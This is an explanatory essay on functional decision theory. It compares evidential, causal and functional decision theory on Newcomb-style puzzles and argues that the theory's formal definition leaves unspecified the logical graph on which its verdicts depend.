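# The unspecified logical graph in the formal definition of functional decision theory

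## The decision problems and the three theories

According to functional decision theory (FDT), a theory of rational choice, an agent should pick the output of her decision algorithm that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two established theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Their work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. To apply FDT, an agent needs to know what depends on her algorithm's output. Yudkowsky and Soares put that information into a graph, which they treat as an input to the theory, and they give no method for building it. Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether this is a gap that further work will fill or a fault in the theory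 itself. Their arguments rely on a few puzzle cases and a small amount of formalism.

### Four problems

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of the puzzles, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases fills box B and leaves. She puts the million in if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Dollars here stand for utility, the measure of how much the agent values an outcome.

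| | Prediction: one-boxing | Prediction: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing (the bottom row) pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing. Yet one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000.

The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same four payoffs but no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. They cannot communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

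In the smoking lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, makes both boxes transparent. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full. Should the agent still leave the $1,000 in box A?

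### Expected utility and conditioning

Under all three theories a rational agent maximises expected utility. The expected utility of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(act) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing after studying at 1, failing after studying at −8, passing without studying at 5 and failing without studying at −2. She should study, even though not studying seems to dominate because she prefers it whether she passes or fails. The dominance argument fails because studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%. With these probabilities, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1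 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

Everyone agrees about the student, but they disagree about how to interpret the word "if" in the formula. One interpretation is conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B. In effect, one discards every possibility in which B is false and asks how much of the remainder has A in it. To condition on an act is to revise one's beliefs as though one had just learned that one would perform it. According to EDT, one should pick the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it.

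A follower of EDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because one-boxing would be strong evidence that the million is there. She cooperates with her twin for a similar reason. In the smoking lesion problem, she refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. When the boxes are transparent, she takes both because she has already seen the million, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

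Critics of EDT often cite the smoking lesion problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out that when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, this is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though one toss has no influence on the next. Refraining from smoking to get better evidence about one's arteries seems to confuse evidence with causation in the same way. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her own craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, so smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused", because the agent has to be ignorant of her own desires and because nobody in a population of EDT followers would smoke, so the correlation would not exist. They keep the example for its historical importance, and it remains the standard illustration of a correlation that an agent ought to ignore.

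### Causal graphs and the do operator

According to CDT, one should pick the act with the best expected causal effects. Its followers read the "if" causally, and one precise way to do so is with a causal graph. The graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly causes the second. A variable is downstream of another if one can reach it from the other by following arrows forward.

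*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) gives a small version of an example by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A road runs through a field with a sprinkler. A sensor turns the sprinkler on when the sky is clear and leaves it off when it is cloudy. Clouds always bring rain. Rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet, and a wet road is dangerous. So the graph has arrows from clouds to rain and to the sprinkler, from rain and the sprinkler to the wet road, and from the wet road to danger.

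Suppose a passer-by sees that the sprinkler is off. She can conclude that the sky is cloudy, so it is raining and the road is wet. This is conditioning, which can follow an arrow backwards (here, from sprinkler to clouds) as readily as forwards. Now suppose a farmer switches the sprinkler off by hand on a clear day. To work out what happens, one replaces the rule that ties the sprinkler to the weather with "off" and recomputes every variable downstream of the sprinkler. The weather is not downstream, so it stays clear. With no rain and the sprinkler off, the road is dry and therefore safe.

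Pearl's do operator sets one variable and recomputes only the variables downstream of it. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, describes the difference between conditioning and this operator as one between "seeing and doing". The calculation depends on the graph, so if someone drew an arrow from the sprinkler to the clouds, the same operator would imply that the farmer could change the weather by turning on the sprinkler.

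A follower of CDT applies the operator to her own act. In Newcomb's problem, her act doesn't affect the contents of box B, so she assigns the same probability to box B being full whichever act she considers, and she expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes. She defects against her twin because nothing she does in her room affects what the twin does. In the smoking lesion problem, she smokes. She also takes both boxes when they are transparent and she sees that both are full.

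Opponents of CDT object that in three of these four cases a CDT agent can expect to end up poorer than someone who chooses differently. Causal decision theorists usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person is not to blame for the options she faces. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a thought experiment about two binding contracts. The first, which takes effect before the predictor makes her prediction, would commit a CDT agent to one-boxing. The second, which takes effect before the cancer spreads, would commit her to refusing cigarettes. She would eagerly sign the first, since it would cause the predictor to fill the box, and turn down the second as useless. So even by her own standards, a predictor and a lesion are different kinds of thing. The argument identifies the difference that FDT relies on, which is that the predictor works out what the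 agent's reasoning will lead to and a lesion does not. It does not prove that one-boxing is rational, since a causal decision theorist can consistently say that it is wise to acquire a disposition to one-box and unwise to act on it.

### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that difference with an example from arithmetic. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world, perhaps of different design, are both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, though not certain, since a cosmic ray might have hit a circuit. The calculators agree because they compute the same function. Their agreement requires no signal between them and no shared history. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would agree as well.

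When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, what she writes depends on the output, because she would have written something different if the output had been different. A coincidental match doesn't count as subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

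FDT applies this idea to choice. It treats a decision algorithm as a function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent's twin computes the same function, and Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of it, so the predictor's head contains something like a twin. A follower of CDT imagines her act changing, while a follower of FDT imagines a change in the output of her algorithm and in everything that subjunctively depends on it. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) gives the rule as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

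A follower of FDT cooperates with her twin, because if her reasoning led her to defect, her twin's would too. She one-boxes, because if her reasoning led her to take both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left box B empty. She smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute anything about her choice, and her chance of having it is the same in both scenarios she imagines. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that one cannot consistently both one-box and smoke, but a follower of FDT does both.

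When both boxes are transparent, an agent following functional decision theory leaves the $1,000 even though she can see the million. She reasons that if her algorithm returned "take both" on seeing two full boxes, the predictor would very likely have foreseen that, and she would now be looking at an empty box. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, finds this verdict highly counterintuitive in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, while Yudkowsky and Soares accept and defend it.

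| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

### Supposing the impossible

The farmer could have left the sprinkler switch alone, and it is easy to describe a world in which he did. A deterministic algorithm, however, could not have returned a different output for the same input, because its output for each input is a mathematical fact. There is no possible world in which 6288 + 1048 equals anything but 7336, and for the same reason there is none in which an algorithm that returns "one-box" on a given input returns "two-box" on that input. A machine may malfunction and display the wrong answer, but then it has failed to compute the function, and the function's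 value is unchanged.

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part could not have been true. An agent who runs a deterministic algorithm to choose between two options must compare what would happen if the algorithm returned one answer with what would happen if it returned the other. One of these suppositions is true and the other is impossible, but she does not know which until she has finished deliberating.

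The standard logic of conditionals does not help her. On Robert Stalnaker's 1968 analysis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the nearest possible world where A holds, and it is automatically true when there is no such world. No possible world makes 6288 + 1048 equal 3159, so it is true that if the sum were 3159, the calculator in Tokyo would display 3159, and also true that it would display 7336. An agent who reasoned this way about an answer her algorithm does not return could equally well conclude that the predictor had filled the box or that the predictor had left it empty. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a shorter presentation of FDT, Soares and Levinstein (2017) concede that a full statement of the theory needs an account on which some conditionals with impossible antecedents are true and others false.

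Most people have some intuition about what else would change if a calculation had a different result. If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, a working pink calculator in Tokyo would presumably display 3159 and still be pink. But it is unclear whether 1048 + 6288 would also be 3159, or whether 6289 + 1048 would be 3160 or still 7337. The cases that matter to FDT raise the same difficulty. When an agent supposes that her algorithm returns "two-box", an exact copy of it should return "two-box" as well. It is much less clear what would happen to a predictor who worked from a page of notes about her, or to a stranger who merely tends to think as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares require her to imagine changing all and only the things that subjunctively depend on the output, but she can't do this until something specifies which things those are.

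## What the formal definition says and what it takes as given

In the formal definition of FDT, a graph specifies what changes along with the algorithm's output, and the agent needs to have the graph before she starts to deliberate. Yudkowsky and Soares reach that definition in four equations. The first equation covers EDT, CDT and FDT alike. An agent should perform the act a that maximises

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) × U(oⱼ)   (1)

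x is everything she has observed so far, o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, and U(oⱼ) is the utility of outcome oⱼ. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability that oⱼ would come about in the hypothetical scenario where she performs a after observing x. The hooked arrow means "if", in a sense that differs between the three theories and that equation (1) doesn't specify. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the decision theorist James Joyce, who proved in 1999 that anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will maximise an expression of this form. Because Joyce left the constraints on the arrow as a free parameter, his theorem applies to both FDT and CDT and can't help anyone choose between them.

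Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the equation as a procedure. The agent starts with a model of the world. For each act, she alters the model to get a picture of how things might look if she performed that act, and calculates the picture's expected utility. She then performs the act with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these pictures to notes on scratch paper and do not claim that each corresponds to a possible world. The theories differ in what the model must contain and in how the agent alters it.

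### The evidential and causal equations

An agent who follows EDT needs only her probabilities, P:

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)   (2)

"Argmaxₐ" means "the act a for which the following quantity is greatest". V is the utility of the outcome, E(V | ...) is its expected value conditional on what follows the bar, and OBS and ACT are variables for what the agent observes and does. In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on one-boxing gives a 99% chance that box B is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. If the agent is certain she will not perform some act, she leaves it out of the comparison, since conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero.

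CDT requires a second input, the causal graph G:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)   (3)

In Newcomb's problem, applying the do operator to ACT leaves the probability that box B is full unchanged, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to construct this G, but refer the reader to Pearl, who studied in detail how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment.

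### From the true operator to the graph

A follower of FDT intervenes on a mathematical fact, so her probabilities must cover mathematical facts. P will contain a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability (one hopes) on 7336. It will also contain a variable for what FDT returns when given the agent's own inputs. This variable is the output node. Yudkowsky and Soares first write a version of the theory that has no graph:

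FDT*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = a))

The `true` operator would take any logical sentence and update P to represent the scenario in which that sentence holds. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. Both are claims about prime numbers that nobody had proved in 2017. With such an operator, an agent could evaluate any counterpossible. But Yudkowsky and Soares immediately add that "it's not clear how to define" one, and that "Fortunately, we don't have to."

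Their reason is an analogy with CDT. A causal decision theorist takes the causal structure of the world as an input, so a functional decision theorist can take its logical, mathematical and computational structure as an input too. Given a graph that shows how changing a logical variable affects all the others, Pearl's do operator can take the place of the true operator:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))   (4)

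Underlining a symbol puts its value into a variable's name. If x is 3, then Z followed by an underlined x is the variable name Z3. So FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲), with underlines, is a variable inside the agent's model whose name includes her particular P, G and x. FDT(P, G, x), without underlines, is the act that the theory recommends, which she finds by manipulating the variable.

This looks circular, because the variable is part of P and G and its name contains P and G. Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons why the circle is harmless. First, an agent can have a variable for a quantity without knowing its value, much as one can write "the trillionth digit of π" without computing it. Second, the logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. Programmers use the same technique, known as quining, to write programs that print their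 own source code. Such a program stores a template of itself with a gap, and fills the gap with the template. These two points explain how the agent can refer to her own algorithm, but not what else changes when she imagines a different output.

Equation (4) also differs from equation (3) in how it handles observations. A follower of CDT who learns x conditions on OBS = x. Equation (4) does not include this condition, and x appears only in the name of the node. An agent who sees a full box intervenes on FDT(P̲, G̲, full), and one who sees an empty box intervenes on FDT(P̲, G̲, empty). Neither rules out the scenarios in which she would have seen something else. So a follower of FDT can look at a full transparent box and still count the likelihood of its being empty as a reason against two-boxing.

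### What the graph has to contain

To apply equation (4) to the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent first needs a list of variables: the output node, her act, her twin's act and her payoff. To make this list, she must judge whether her twin's reasoning shares her output node or has its own. In a problem where she might observe different things, she needs an output node for each possible observation and a rule for which node controls her act.

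Then she needs the arrows that leave the output node, because the do operator holds fixed everything that isn't downstream. Nobody disputes the arrow to her own act, but the verdict depends on whether there is also an arrow to her twin's act. If there is, and the twin is an exact copy, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. If there isn't, she has some fixed probability q that her twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so she defects, as a follower of CDT would. Yudkowsky and Soares show that equations (2), (3) and (4) agree whenever the act causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the output node. In the twin case, FDT differs from CDT because of the arrow from the output node to the twin's act, which bypasses the agent's own act.

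To calculate expected values, the agent needs the graph's arrows and a rule for computing each variable from the variables that point to it. Strictly, these rules belong to P. For example, if the twin's act matches the output with probability r, the expected value of cooperating is r × $1,000,000 and that of defecting is r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000. The agent should therefore cooperate if r is above 0.5005.

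The rule must have an entry for every act she is considering, including those that her algorithm does not return. For a deterministic algorithm, all but one of these entries specify what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. The true operator was meant to supply this information, whereas the do operator uses the entries and cannot check them. Replacing the true operator with the do operator and a graph therefore gives the theory a precise form but leaves the original difficulty in G.

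A functional decision theorist who prefers another notation to graphs still has to say which things are independent of the output. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they use graphs because graphs are simple and easy to visualise, and that some functional decision theorists do not fully endorse these equations. Their arguments rely only on the independence relations that a graph encodes, for example that the prediction is causally independent of the act.

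### What Yudkowsky and Soares concede

Equation (3) also takes a graph as given, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that equation (4) "rests on shakier philosophical foundations than (3)". Pearl has an account of how to discover causal structure, but nobody had given a comparable formal account for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to construct an accurate graph that includes these dependences, or whether it can be done satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they list it first in their conclusion among the questions the theory raises. They refer the reader to existing work on counterpossibles and on uncertainty about logical facts. They regard the difficulty as technical, and go on to draw their graphs by hand.

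Pearl's methods do not carry over directly to a logical graph, because no one can make an algorithm return a different answer to the same input and watch what happens to the predictor. A farmer, by contrast, can run his sprinkler on some days and not on others, and see when the road gets wet.

In another footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an alternative that would need no graph. Some functional decision theorists hope to condition on logical facts directly:

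FDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | FDT(P̲, x̲) = a)

This is equation (2) with the output node in place of the act, so they call it an evidential version of FDT. It requires conditional probabilities that make sense even when the condition is a false mathematical statement, and they say no formal definition of these exists. An agent who has worked out that her algorithm returns "one-box" gives "two-box" a probability of zero, so conditioning on "two-box" under the usual definition means dividing by zero. They therefore require the graph as an input.

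Equation (4) also differs slightly from the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent chooses a policy, a complete plan assigning an act to every possible observation. She intervenes on a node whose values are policies, then looks up the act that the best policy prescribes for what she has seen. With two acts and two possible observations, there are four policies to compare. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, the difference matters only in some dilemmas with several agents, so they set it aside. For the details of the preferred version, Soares and Levinstein point to Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent knows its own source code, has a string of data containing all its memories and sensory input, and must choose an output string.

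An agent that chooses policies still needs a graph, because she must know what would be different if her algorithm returned another policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) had already listed policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two separate recent insights that called for more research.

### Where the output node came from

Yudkowsky (2009) had proposed a graph of this kind eight years earlier for timeless decision theory, a predecessor of FDT. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gave a formula in which the agent sets the node for "this computation yields A" and works out the consequences by Pearl's method. Yudkowsky admitted to "some visible incompletenesses" in how to generate the graphs. He had no general way to include computations that depend on other computations, correlate with them uncertainly, or reason about them abstractly without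 simulating them. He thought the theory still improved on CDT, whose supporters, he said, took all their counterfactuals as given.

Soon afterwards, Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, asked which node in a Pearl-style graph should represent the agent's choice. If the node is the agent's act, the result is CDT, and the agent two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. If it is the agent's "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions, the agent one-boxes, because the predictor scans that circuitry and the scan affects what goes into the box. The agent also one-boxes if the node is the output of the algorithm that the circuitry runs, as in Yudkowsky's proposal.

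The last two options lead to different choices in a prisoner's dilemma where the opponent cannot scan the agent. An agent who chooses her innards will defect, because her circuitry has no physical effect on what the opponent does. An agent who chooses her algorithm's output will cooperate if she thinks it likely enough that the opponent is running "their same algorithm", a phrase Salamon puts in quotation marks and does not define. Pearl's methods can in principle find every arrow that leaves a piece of circuitry, because these are ordinary causal arrows. A theorist who moves the choice to the algorithm's output needs arrows from that output to whatever counts as running the same algorithm, wherever it is, and Pearl's methods were not designed to find those.

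Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gave a fuller argument for including such a node. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both transistor by transistor. She knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 but hasn't worked out which, so she gives each a probability of 50%. In an ordinary causal graph, because she knows the complete initial state of both machines, she must treat their displays as independent. She would then have to give a 25% chance to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. But no sensible person would pay even 10 cents for a ticket that wins $100 in that event. Adding a node for the product, with arrows to both displays, reduces the probability of a mismatch to almost zero.

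This is a good argument for giving identical computations a common node, but it helps much less with a predictor who is right 999 times in 1,000 without running an exact simulation. If the agent's computation and the predictor's had separate, unconnected nodes, an observer could learn nothing about the box from watching the agent choose, which is absurd. So Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error to it. He justifies the arrow's direction by saying that a change in the agent's computation would lead the predictor to change her simulation, while a change in the simulation would not change the agent's behaviour.

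That is a claim about what would happen if a computation were different, so it assumes some of what the graph is supposed to provide. Yudkowsky calls the reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". He attributes this to using Bayesian networks, which include Pearl's graphs, to represent uncertainty about related mathematical propositions, for which they are "not obviously suited". If A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, someone who knows A can deduce D, so learning C adds nothing. But if A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, someone who knows A may still be unsure about D, and learning C will help. The doubt about Pearl's framework that he and Soares expressed in 2017 therefore dates back to at least 2010.

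### Algorithms that are merely similar

Soares and Levinstein define FDT with essentially equation (4), but they concede more, writing that a full specification also needs "a notion of similarity between algorithms". They think it is clear enough what depends on what in the cases they discuss. The concession appears in the abstract of their 2017 workshop version but not in the abstract published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

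Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence for systems that compute the same function. Soares and Levinstein also want an agent's output to vary together with the output of a predictor that has a decent but imperfect model of the agent, and so computes a slightly different function. Even a complete theory of what would follow if one function had a different output would have to be extended to say how far that change carries over to similar functions.

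They do offer some guidance for drawing the graph. All instances of one function must change together, and no physical condition such as a brain lesion can have an arrow into the output node, because FDT with fixed inputs has a fixed output that no lesion could alter. They also suggest that an agent can partly read the dependencies off her own conditional probabilities. In their example, 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The prediction does not depend on her algorithm, so she should two-box. Her probabilities reflect this, because once she takes her eye colour into account, her choice gives her no further information about the prediction. But if she is certain what her algorithm returns, she has no probabilities conditional on its other outputs, and she needs those to draw the arrows.

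Soares and Levinstein also allow for an agent who doesn't know which graph is right. She calculates an act's expected utility under each candidate graph and averages the results, weighted by her probability for each graph. Suppose that in the twin prisoner's dilemma she gives probability c to the graph with an arrow to an exact copy and the rest to the graph without one. Cooperating gains $999,000 under the graph with the arrow and loses $1,000 under the other, so she should cooperate if c is above 0.001, even if she is almost sure that there is no arrow. But the formula requires a list of candidate graphs and a probability for each, and she needs some idea of what would make one graph more accurate than another to assign those probabilities.

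## The graphs drawn for the worked examples

To compare the three theories, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine three agents who follow the equations exactly. Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT and Fiona follows FDT. For each decision problem, they give the agents' probabilities, describe one graph for Carl and another for Fiona, and work out what each agent does. Fiona's choice depends on a few arrows in her graph. Changing one of these arrows and repeating the calculation with the same numbers would show how much depends on it, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not do this.

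### Newcomb's problem

In Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output node to her act and to the predictor's prediction. The prediction determines whether box B is full, and her payoff depends on the box and her act. In Carl's graph, which has no output node, his predisposition causes both his act and the prediction, and he intervenes on the act.

Fiona first sets the output node to "one-box". Because an arrow runs from that node to the prediction, the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99, and one-boxing is worth $990,000. When she sets the node to "two-box", the probability becomes 0.01, and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Eve gets the same totals by conditioning on her act, and both agents one-box.

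Without the arrow from the output node to the prediction, the box has some fixed probability of being full, whatever Fiona's algorithm returns. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, so she takes both boxes, as Carl does.

The arrow also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to a common objection. The objection is that Fiona can work out that she is going to one-box, so she is already 99% sure that box B is full and might as well take the extra $1,000. They reply that when she considers two-boxing, she imagines her algorithm returning something else and changes the prediction to match. They compare this to supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false, in which case one should expect elliptic curves to have different properties too. Without the arrow, the reply fails because her 99% confidence would carry over into both scenarios, and she would compare $990,000 for one-boxing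 with $991,000 for two-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to the dominance argument also relies on the arrow to the prediction. Two-boxing dominates if one holds the prediction fixed while varying the act. They point out that every method of constructing hypothetical scenarios has its own notion of dominance, and that FDT's version holds fixed the dependence between output and prediction, so a two-boxer does worse. But if the graph lacks that arrow, it contains no such dependence, and two-boxing dominates by FDT's standard as well as by CDT's.

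Yudkowsky and Soares justify the arrow by saying that Fiona takes the predictor to be good at reasoning about FDT. Soares and Levinstein, who draw essentially the same graph, simply assume that the prediction is "dependent in some way upon the agent's algorithm". Elsewhere they suggest that reliability is enough. In a problem where Death predicts which city the agent will be in and goes there to meet her, they write that if Death is reliable, his decision depends on her algorithm whatever means he uses, even if he only looks her up in an appointment book. Yet they deny that the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm when the predictor judges by eye colour, although this predictor could be right about 99% of blue-eyed people, as good a record as that of Newcomb's predictor. A good record alone therefore can't justify the arrow.

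### The smoking lesion

For Eve and Carl, the smoking lesion problem is Newcomb's problem with different labels. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this observation to Gibbard and Harper, and reuse the probabilities from Newcomb's problem after renaming the variables:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|
| Predisposition to one-box / to two-box | No lesion / lesion |
| Prediction of one-boxing / of two-boxing | No cancer / cancer |
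| Box B full / empty | Alive / dead |
| One-box / two-box | Refrain / smoke |

Eve again compares $990,000 with $11,000, so she refrains. Carl again finds that the act in the bottom row is worth $1,000 more whatever the state of the world, so he smokes. Since EDT has no graph and Carl's causal graph has the same shape in both problems, neither can treat the two problems differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a new graph for Fiona. It has no arrow from any output node to cancer because, they explain, the cancer, unlike the prediction, does not depend on the output of her algorithm. A lesion can't alter what FDT returns for given inputs, so they represent its influence on her act by using two output nodes, one for each set of preferences she might have. She values smoking at $1,000 with the lesion and at −$1 without it. Both output nodes have arrows to her act, and so does the lesion, which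 determines which of the two nodes controls the act. Fiona can't tell by introspection which preferences she has.

Suppose that she does have the lesion, and so the taste for smoking. Let p be her probability that she has it, and let q be her probability that her algorithm would return "smoke" if she had the other preferences. She intervenes on the node for the preferences she actually has. This leaves p unchanged, because the lesion isn't downstream of the node. Her two totals are:

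Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of escaping cancer with the lesion, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance without it. The totals differ by p × $1,000, where p is the probability that this node controls her act and $1,000 is the value of smoking. If p is 0.2 and q is 0, the expected value is $794,200 if she smokes and $794,000 if she refrains, so she smokes.

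If Fiona had instead reused her Newcomb graph with the new labels, an arrow would run from her output node to cancer. Setting the node to "refrain" would give her a 99% chance of living, worth $990,000. Setting it to "smoke" would give her a 1% chance of living, and smoking would be worth $11,000. She would refrain, as Eve does. FDT therefore recommends both one-boxing and smoking only because Yudkowsky and Soares draw different graphs for the two problems.

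The frequencies of acts and outcomes don't determine which graph is right. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the correct value of q is 0, since an agent who slightly dislikes smoking has no reason to smoke. In a population of agents like Fiona, then, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Cancer develops in 99% of the smokers and 1% of the nonsmokers. This correlation between smoking and cancer is exactly as strong as the one between two-boxing and an empty box, yet Fiona ignores the first and takes the second into account.

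### Inborn conditions with and without an arrow

It seems natural that the output of an agent's algorithm should make no difference to a lesion she was born with, but Soares and Levinstein do not treat every inborn trait this way. In a problem by the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She thinks the world would be better without them, but she very much wants to live and is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Soares and Levinstein grant that people are born psychopaths or not, and that pressing the button can't cause anyone to become one. They still draw an arrow from the output node to psychopathy, because they take psychopathy to consist of dispositions to act in certain ways, and the agent's algorithm determines what she would do. Fiona reasons that if she pressed the button she would be a psychopath, so she does not press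 it.

Without that arrow, her probability of being a psychopath is the same whether she imagines pressing the button or not. She then presses the button if she thinks that probability is low enough. Soares and Levinstein call their graph the most natural one and accept that there are others. In a footnote, they describe an alternative in which psychopathy bypasses the agent's reasoning and partly controls her acts directly.

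They use that alternative for Murder Lesion, a problem that James Joyce discussed in 2012. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve and makes the hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot and all of them miss, which makes life in the country much worse (−30). Of the people without it, 10% shoot and all of them hit, which makes life better (+10). Not shooting is worth 0.

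Soares and Levinstein concede that this description doesn't settle how the lesion and the algorithm jointly produce the act, so they choose one version. In it, some people shoot or abstain automatically, and the lesion affects how likely they are to do each. Otherwise the algorithm controls the act. No arrow connects the output node to the lesion. When the algorithm is in control, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so Fiona shoots.

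Suppose one draws an arrow from the output node to the lesion, as Soares and Levinstein do for psychopathy, and takes the probabilities from the original population. Out of every 100 people, 16 shoot with the lesion and 8 without it, so two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion. Shooting is then worth ⅔ × (−30) + ⅓ × 10, or about −16.7, so Fiona doesn't shoot. Soares and Levinstein treat the cases differently because a tremor in the hands isn't a disposition to choose. But this is a view about the nature of psychopathy and lesions, and they had to settle it before FDT could recommend anything.

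### Transparent boxes

When both boxes are transparent, Fiona might see box B full or empty, so her graph has a separate node for her algorithm's output in each case. The prediction is about what she would do if she saw both boxes full, so it depends on the node for a full box B. The prediction also determines what she sees, and therefore which node controls her act.

Fiona sees that box B is full, and intervenes on the "full" node. Let q now be her probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. There are four cases:

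| Output on seeing box B full | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | box B full, $1,000,000 | box B empty, q × $1,000 |
| Two-box | box B empty, q × $1,000 | box B full, $1,001,000 |

The one-boxing row is worth $990,000 + $10q and the two-boxing row is worth $10,010 + $990q. The correct value of q is 1, because nobody gains by leaving $1,000 next to an empty box. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000, so Fiona one-boxes.

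These totals include cases in which box B is empty, although Fiona is looking at a full one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, finds this unacceptable because FDT treats the million as irrelevant even though the agent can see it. Yudkowsky and Soares intend this, since equation (4) does not condition on observations.

However, the expression they display for this calculation is the expected value of V given both the intervention on the "full" node and the observation OBS = full. The totals above do not condition on the observation.

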